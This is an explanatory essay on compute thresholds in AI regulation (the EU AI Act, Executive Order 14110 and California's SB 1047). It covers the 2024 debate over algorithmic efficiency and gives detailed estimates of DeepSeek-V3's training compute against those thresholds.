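# DeepSeek-V3 and the case against fixed compute thresholds in AI law

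## Training compute and the laws that used it as a trigger, 2023 to 2024

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its developers reported results close to those of the leading American systems with much less computation. Some laws set compute thresholds, which are fixed amounts of training computation above which the law presumes risk or imposes duties on the developer. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the amount at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the amount that American lawmakers had usually chosen. Critics took the model as proof that such thresholds were obsolete. Judging that claim requires knowing what the thresholds count, why lawmakers chose that quantity, and how the laws treated models above and below them.

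### Counting operations

A developer trains a language model by feeding it text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers stored inside it, so that it predicts the next token better. This is done through arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Each addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

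FLOP in this sense measures a total amount of computation and is easily confused with the operations per second that chip makers advertise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. The chip's rating would then correspond to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain how to convert one to the other. Nvidia's A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, a share called utilisation. An outsider who knows the number of chips, the length of the run and the likely utilisation can estimate the training compute by multiplying them by the rated speed.

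Another estimate needs no knowledge of the hardware. For an ordinary language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At a utilisation of 40 per cent, 10,000 A100 chips would need about eight weeks to do this. The rule leaves out some smaller terms. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters go into the formula.

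### Why compute stood in for capability

Legislators took an interest in the number of operations in a training run because it bears on what the finished model can do. The link comes from scaling laws. Researchers trained language models of many sizes and found that loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions, fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose, provided that parameters and training data grew alongside it. The curve was regular enough that a developer could extend it from a series of small models to forecast how well a much larger one would predict text, before paying to train it.

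A model that predicts text well is not necessarily able to do something dangerous. Lower prediction error, or loss, generally comes with better performance on practical tasks, but performance can improve in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and they conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

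The relation between compute and capability also assumes that methods stay the same. Better algorithms and data raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces. Critics were already arguing before DeepSeek-V3 that these improvements would make any fixed threshold less effective over time.

Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run on text, further complicates compute thresholds. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute of the main run, and took 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case that they knew of. Yet they cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They advise regulators to count only the main run, because the scaling laws describe only that run and because developers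 fine-tune the same model repeatedly. EU legislators instead chose to count all compute used to enhance the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation. Post-training used a small enough share of compute in 2024 that including it made little difference to the total.

Regulators use training compute, despite its crudeness as a proxy, largely because it is known before training starts. A regulator who wants a developer to guard a model against theft during training has to identify that model before it exists, and nobody can run a capability test on an untrained model. Developers know the compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips. The EU's legislators relied on this point in the preamble to the AI Act. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that training takes so much planning that providers can tell before it ends whether a model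 will cross the threshold.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer ran and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a run costs roughly $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and roughly $70 million at 10^26. These estimates assume what they call a rather optimistic rental price and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A high enough threshold therefore spares universities and small firms without a written exemption.

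They add that compute is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular benchmark and lose little else, but cutting training compute produces a weaker model. They acknowledge that this holds only if training methods stay the same, and they class efficiency gains as natural progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters less if the worry is what a model can do rather than whether its developer cheated, since the developer's motives don't change the capabilities of a model below the threshold.

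Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be used as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination, and that the safeguards required should then depend on tests of the models themselves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise calls compute the best proxy available before deployment and recommends regular reviews of whether it still works.

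### The American triggers

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order (Federal Register, 2023) starts with a definition based on capability. A "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

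Companies could hardly know in advance which of their models would fit that description, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of these models had to tell the government their training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. These duties did not bar anyone from training or releasing a model.

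The order also covered the owners of large computing clusters, for which it set a threshold based on speed, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* page. The order was still in force when DeepSeek-V3 came out a few weeks earlier.

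State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The bill's compute threshold for a "covered model" was 10^26 operations, which the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted mirrored the figure in Biden's order. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered models above that threshold and certain other models, which *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a site arguing for the bill, paraphrased as "other models with similar capabilities". By the time the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined the bill, a covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices.

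At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost condition would have exempted some developers who passed the compute threshold, and the bill would have applied only from about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The bill's supporters estimated that any run of 10^26 would cost over $100 million, so whether there was a gap depends on which estimate is right. But the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. A dollar threshold that rises only with inflation therefore corresponds to more and more FLOP over time, without any vote or regulation.

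AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, contains the rest of the definition. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced the compute figures, and the old ones would have stayed in force until it did. The bill's duties went beyond reporting. Before training a model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September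 2024.

### The European Union's presumption

According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), the AI Act's drafters first organised it around AI systems and the contexts of their use, but the arrival of ChatGPT and similar models during the negotiations led lawmakers to add a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models applied only from 2 August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 appeared between those dates, when the threshold was already law but nobody had to comply with it yet.

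All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *Article 51* (European Commission) places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities" according to appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111* (European Commission), in the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve.

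Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the model has them, and the provider bears the burden of showing that it does not. As Article 51 is worded, a model could also qualify on benchmarks alone, at any level of compute, though in 2024 the Act set no benchmark score for this. In the recital, the legislators described compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability as things stood when the Act took effect.

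The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. With the notification, the provider may try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally presents none. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, it rejects it and the model stays in the category.

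A model below 10^25 FLOP is not necessarily outside the category. The Commission may designate it, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. For this decision it has to consider seven criteria in an annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
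- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex assigns no weights or minimum scores to its criteria. A provider must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

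The Commission can use designation to cover a model that has the capabilities the Act is aimed at but falls below its compute threshold. Under the presumption for models above the threshold, classification starts from a number the provider already has, with a deadline of two weeks. Designation requires officials to notice the model, gather evidence on several criteria and take a decision. Under Article 52, the Commission "may" designate such a model but does not have to, so the protection designation offers depends on whether the Commission uses it.

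Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it can adopt without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. It has considerable room to judge when an amendment is necessary, and the article does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

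### The few largest models, or every model of a given capability

A compute threshold can be used to pick out the few largest models of the day for close scrutiny by regulators, or to catch every model that reaches a given level of capability, no matter who built it or how little it cost to train. These two purposes may be hard to tell apart when a legislature first sets the number, since the largest models are usually also the most capable.

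A compute threshold meant to pick out only the few largest models has to rise over time, while one meant to catch a given capability has to fall. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run of one year is only a sixteenth of the largest run two years later, and many more models cross it. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold gradually misses too many models that have it.

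Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that as efficiency improves, it becomes increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability with a compute figure. The European Commission gives a similar purpose for the EU threshold. In its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it says the 10^25 FLOP threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from "a handful of companies".

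But the most advanced models are the ones trained with the most compute only as long as developers are about equally efficient. A model that matched the leaders with a third of the compute would meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities but fall below the compute threshold at which the Act presumes a model has them.

The stated aims of Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 mostly concern dangers that do not depend on how a model compares with its rivals, such as helping people to make weapons of mass destruction. Their shared threshold of 10^26 operations fits those aims less well. SB 1047's supporters said that a model above it would be substantially more powerful than any in existence, so the threshold was a guess about where danger might begin. The final bill also replaced a clause covering similarly capable models with a minimum training cost of $100 million, so it could reach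 only the best-funded developers, whatever a cheaper model turned out to be able to do.

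## The efficiency objection before DeepSeek-V3

Well before DeepSeek released V3, researchers had measured how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling. By the autumn of 2024, critics had concluded that developers would eventually be able to build models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers while staying below the new laws' thresholds. Defenders of thresholds had already published their answers to this objection.

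### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

For language models, the estimate of the time came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at MIT or at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated how much less compute a newer model needs than an older one to predict text equally well. The team compared published results rather than retraining old models. They gathered more than 400 language models tested on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank, and ran 25 of the tests themselves. About 231 of the models had all the data they needed: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and test error. The data ran from 2012 to 2023.

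They started from a known scaling law, which relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

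Here Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. A model published later performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it was. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

They tried about 90 versions of this model and judged each by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency rose by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. When they pooled the ten best versions, the central estimate changed little, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The data therefore show clearly that efficiency was rising fast, but they give only a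 rough estimate of the rate.

The estimate also covers only prediction error and the main training run. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, so the compute needed for practical capabilities may have fallen faster than their figure suggests. Their method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, and it gives a long-run average, which is a poor guide to any single year. Much of that average came from one invention, the transformer, which is the network design behind nearly all current language models. They estimate that at 10^25 FLOP, the transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

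The researchers were cautious about extrapolating the trend. It implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, but they did not directly observe a reduction close to that size in their data. Some methods help only in large models, and they saw no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by adopting every modern technique. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later gave more reason for caution, finding that the gains depend heavily on scale and come mostly from a few design changes.

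Ho and colleagues also attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger training runs and only 5 to 40 per cent to better algorithms. So although better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match older results, the leading models surpassed those results mainly because their developers used more compute.

### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a capability needs an amount of training compute C today, and efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years the same capability needs

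C(t) = C / g^t

The requirement therefore falls by a factor of k in ln k / ln g years. At g = 3, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now will take 10^24 FLOP in ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, years. A capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, will take 10^25 FLOP after the same period.

With the central halving time of 8.4 months, a tenfold fall takes 2.3 years, but the interval allows anything from about fifteen months to four years. Even a lawmaker who fully accepted the research could not have said whether a threshold would be out by a factor of ten before the next review or only after the next election.

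By the same formula, if the threshold stays fixed for t years, a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold can do what took g^t times as much when the threshold was set. At g = 3, a model trained with just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP performs, 2.1 years after the law fixed that figure, like an earlier model trained with 10^26. To keep covering models of the same capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

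Much of this could happen within the EU's own timetable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), a capability that needed exactly 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force needed only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year later, when providers first had to comply.

This arithmetic assumes that a rate measured on prediction error also applies to capabilities, and that progress is steady, although the rate is an average over eleven years. Post-training could erode a threshold faster than the arithmetic implies, and erosion could be slower for a capability that appears only in very large models. The formula also describes what is possible with the best available methods, and a developer still has to use those methods to train the model.

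### The critics of 2024

Sara Hooker made the fullest case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. She called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of her evidence is of small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scored well above Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to about 77 per cent in two years.

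These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set their thresholds in operations. A developer can make up for a model's small size by training it on more text, which takes more compute. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, list estimates of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B and 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token implies that Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If Llama 3 8B was trained on the same amount, it took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of Falcon's compute, with less than a twentieth of its parameters. A fivefold reduction is still large, and it supports Hooker's point about efficiency. But Falcon was also below 10^25 FLOP, so the example does not show a newer model falling below a threshold that would have covered the older one.

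Hooker gave several reasons to expect this trend to continue. Cleaner data lets a developer train on less of it. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shifts much of the compute to somebody else's training run. Longer inputs, web search and other tools can improve a model after training while adding little or nothing to its training compute. A new network design could also change the relation between compute and performance, as the transformer had done. She concluded that a fixed threshold would probably produce false negatives, meaning models that regulators ought to examine but that fall below it. She published this objection five months before the release of DeepSeek-V3, which made it famous.

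Hooker also made an argument that does not depend on efficiency gains. Specific abilities do not improve smoothly with compute as loss does, so nobody could predict how much compute would produce a dangerous one. None of the laws explained why it used 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. Biden's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, shows the difficulty. According to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming much riskier than earlier models, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

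She also complained that the laws left the counting rules vague, for instance on whether the developer of a mixture-of-experts model should count the training of every expert (a specialised part of the model) or only of the experts in use at one time. She recommended counting them all. The vagueness matters less if a law counts the operations actually performed, because the usual estimate, based on active parameters and all training tokens, already includes the work of every expert.

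Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with a dynamic one. Each year regulators would examine roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for the risks they care about. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers that draws on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds. The proposal would keep regulators' attention on the leading models without constant amendments. It does less to prevent false negatives. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon would drop out of the top tenth when other models overtook it on the index, even though it would be exactly as dangerous as before. Developers would also find it harder to know before training whether the rules will apply, because that would depend on what their rivals release.

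Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, put more weight on specialised models. In September 2024 they argued that a small model with the right data can match a large one in a narrow and possibly dangerous field. Their main example is image segmentation, which divides a picture into the objects it shows and has uses in military targeting. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a common test, against 73.4 for Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion. This shows a real gap, but mostly in an area the thresholds aren't meant to cover. The EU's threshold applies to general-purpose models, so lowering it would not bring in a model that only segments images.

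They also report that image classifiers improved from 81.8 to 84.4 per cent accuracy in under a year while the required computation fell by 42 per cent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. These totals must be for running a model on a single image, because training on a set of more than a million images takes vastly more. Reducing the computation per image does reduce training compute when the number of training images stays the same, so the example gives the objection some support, but it does not measure training compute itself, which is what the laws use.

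Governor Gavin Newsom brought the objection into politics when he vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and that the public might wrongly feel protected. The criticism applied more to SB 1047, which set a minimum training cost of $100 million, than to the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission designate a cheap model because of its capabilities.

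### The defence of thresholds as a filter

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in August 2024. They accepted that she had found some real difficulties but thought she misjudged what thresholds are for and misdescribed the laws that use them. They had themselves called compute a crude proxy for risk, but they considered it good enough for an initial filter because crossing the threshold leads mainly to notification and tests. They pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although a platform's size is a weak indicator of how harmful it is.

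That answer works well when a threshold catches a harmless model. The developer bears some cost, the tests find nothing alarming, and the regulator can drop the extra requirements. The answer is much weaker when a threshold misses a dangerous model, because a model below the threshold does not undergo the tests that would reveal its capabilities. Heim and Koessler note that other rules cover some of the risks of low-compute models. Those rules can forbid harmful uses, but they do not require developers to look for dangerous capabilities before release.

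They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to react. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth, and suggested that a regulator might set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin against future enhancements. By the formula above, ordinary efficiency gains at g = 3 would use up that margin in about two years.

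They also argued that efficiency does not settle whether a threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but regulators should raise it if experience shows that the models above it are harmless. Cheaper chips may also be a reason to raise it, because they let smaller firms reach a fixed number of operations. Heim and Koessler discuss measures closer to risk, such as capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts the count of operations for efficiency. They would still keep compute as the first step because these are harder to measure, and would add other criteria, such as test results or the number of users, if compute became a worse guide to risk.

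Pistillo and co-authors took a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which was available by November 2024. They treated a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and held that it needs an updating mechanism. They acknowledged that new algorithms could sharply reduce the compute needed for an advanced model and make its capabilities available to many more developers. They suggested that researchers could study how those algorithms scale and perhaps predict the effect.

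Updating a threshold works only if regulators do it often enough. With efficiency tripling every year, a threshold corrected once a year can be three times too high just before each correction. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act anticipated the objection by providing for updates, but neither set a timetable that matched the measured rate of efficiency gains.

Some defenders relied less on updating thresholds than on where danger would first appear. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an undated article, concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If new dangers arise in the leading models, regulators who watch the largest training runs will see them first. This argument supports using a threshold to identify the leading models, but it does not address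 capabilities that leading models had two years ago and much smaller developers can now reproduce.

### Wider access and higher performance

A year before DeepSeek-V3, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why both sides had a point. The price of chips determines how many operations an investment buys, and the algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

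They illustrate this with some capability X and three developers: a company with a very large budget, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can reach X. As efficiency improves, the richer company reaches it first, then the other company, and eventually the individual. By then X has spread widely, but the richer company has moved on to capabilities that the others cannot yet afford.

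Under the erosion formula, if efficiency triples each year and a rival trains with a steady tenth of the leader's compute, the rival reaches the leader's present level after about 2.1 years. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and companies can use this interval to prepare defences, for example by finding software flaws with the stronger models before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that the head start is of little use. The interval disappears if the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them.

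Falling chip prices let a developer with a fixed budget reach a given capability sooner. After 2.1 years, a dollar buys about twice as much computation, so a capability that by then needs a tenth of the operations costs about a twentieth as much. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the cost of chip time would fall to about $350,000. Under a law that counts operations, however, cheaper chips bring more developers above the threshold, while better algorithms let more developers reach the same capability below it.

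Because of the access effect, regulators have to keep lowering a threshold that is meant to catch every model with a given capability, and it eventually covers the university groups and small firms that a high threshold exempts. Pilz and colleagues therefore claim only that overseeing the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks for a time.

The performance effect is a problem for thresholds set just above existing models to give warning of new capabilities, as the American figure of 10^26 was. A leading developer can reach new capabilities by using better methods with the same amount of compute, and so stay below the threshold. In practice this mattered less while leading developers were also increasing their training compute about fourfold a year, because at that rate they would soon pass any fixed threshold.

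Neither effect much weakens a threshold meant only to identify the few most advanced models, as long as developers all have similar methods and regulators raise the threshold as training runs grow. Pilz and colleagues first assumed similar methods. When they relaxed that assumption, they expected differences in methods to favour the largest spenders, who could hire the best researchers and were publishing less and less about their techniques.

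The differences could also favour developers with fewer chips. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an undated essay, points out that start-ups, universities and, because of American export controls, most Chinese companies have an obvious reason to economise on compute. It adds that thresholds give developers another reason. If such a developer found better methods before the leaders did, its model could equal theirs without being among the largest. At g = 3, the developer would need methods about one year ahead of a leader's to match it with a third of the compute.

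## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained and how much compute it used

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by the company's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), says that their network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand. The paper contrasts this with the clusters of industry leaders, which had tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

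DeepSeek described the training run in a technical report released with the model in December 2024. The report has enough detail for outsiders to estimate the training compute in more than one way. DeepSeek released the model's weights, so anyone can check how many parameters V3 has. Outsiders have to rely on the company's figures for the amount of training text and the hours of chip time.

### The reported run

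V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Some sources give 685 billion because the released files contain another 14 billion parameters in an extra module, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains. The main run used 14.8 trillion tokens of text and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 chip-hours teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 on post-training.

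Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours in total. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Post-training took about 0.2 per cent of the chip time, well below the 1 per cent of compute that Heim and Koessler considered usual for fine-tuning.

### Compute from parameters and tokens

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, with only the active parameters counted, gives

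6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same calculation and rounds the result to 3 × 10^24. It confirms the model's size from the published configuration file, whose dimensions imply 653 billion parameters in the routed experts alone.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to estimate V3's training compute at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3, close to the reported number. The formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours. The reported figure is only slightly higher, which suggests that V3 did not break the earlier scaling laws and that its low total follows from known properties of its design.

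Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token, somewhat more than the 222 billion the rule gives. The rule leaves out the work of comparing the tokens of a text with one another, which probably explains most of the difference. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, their count comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Depending on the count, training V3 used 33 to 37 per cent of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and less than 4 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26.

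### Checking the total against the chips

The reported chip time is a check on this total. The main run used 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations per second to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Whether an H800 could do this depends on its peak speed, and chip makers' figures for that need careful reading. Nvidia lists the H100 SXM, the faster of two versions, at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but marks the figure with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen, which runs a cluster of these chips, explains that the starred figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, about 989 trillion.

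DeepSeek's H800s were also the SXM version. Zhao and colleagues describe them as similar to the H100 but with slower links between chips and weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which this kind of training does not need. They report an average speed of 385 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 38.9 per cent, which together imply the same peak of about 989 trillion. The simpler rule gives a utilisation of about 35 per cent. Both figures are reasonable for a large training run.

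The check is not fully independent, because it takes the total from the parameter count and tests only whether the chips could have performed that many operations in the reported time. The speed the engineers reported, 385 trillion, also matches their own count of operations per token multiplied by the 273 billion tokens that the cluster processed each day. DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, so falsifying one would have required adjusting several others to fit.

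Someone who trusts only the reported chip-hours can still calculate an upper limit on the training compute. If the chips had run at their 16-bit peak for all 2.788 million hours, they would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But V3's training used 8-bit numbers for most multiplications, and the chips' 8-bit peak is twice as high. To reach the threshold, they would have had to run at about half of that higher peak.

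Early outside estimates of V3's training compute differed because they were based on different peak chip speeds and utilisation. An estimate in *artemium's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, was based on 40 per cent of an 8-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second, which gives 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the chip than DeepSeek used and calculated a utilisation of 23 per cent of its 8-bit peak. Utilisation was about 17 per cent of the peak of the version DeepSeek used. An estimate from hardware alone can therefore easily be off by a factor of two, which matters to a regulator checking a developer whose total is close to a threshold. V3 was far enough below the EU threshold that none of these assumptions would put it above.

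### How far below the thresholds

With the same number of active parameters, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens to cross the EU threshold, three times as many as it used. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, it would have needed about 450 trillion.

Most of this distance comes from the mixture-of-experts design. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have taken

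6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or eighteen times as much as V3. It would have been six times over the EU threshold, though still under the American one.

That comparison overstates V3's advantage, since a dense model of that size would probably be more capable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek tested both models and V3 generally scored higher. Zhao and colleagues put Llama's training at 2,448 billion operations per token. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, reports that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the total is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly ten times V3's.

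Willison also reports that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as V3. This ratio is close to the ratio of their training compute because both companies' chips ran at similar average speeds, about 330 trillion operations per second for Meta's. The EU's presumption covers a model with Llama's training compute but not one that used a tenth as much and did at least as well on most of the tests.

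### Fewer operations per token

A compute threshold reflects an improvement in training only if the improvement changes the number of operations. Of V3's main techniques, expert routing changed that number most directly.

Each of V3's 61 layers has an attention part, which relates a token to the others in the text, and a part that processes each token separately. In 58 of the layers, DeepSeek split the second part into 257 experts, each a small network with its own parameters. One of them is shared, which means that it processes every token. For the other 256, the layer works as follows:

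1. A small router calculates a score for each expert, based on the token.
2. The layer selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the selected experts with higher scores.

The remaining 248 experts are not used for that token, although they may be used for the next one. DeepSeek's previous model, V2, had 236 billion parameters and used 155 billion operations per token. V3 has nearly three times as many parameters but, according to Zhao and colleagues, needs only about 1.6 times as many operations per token.

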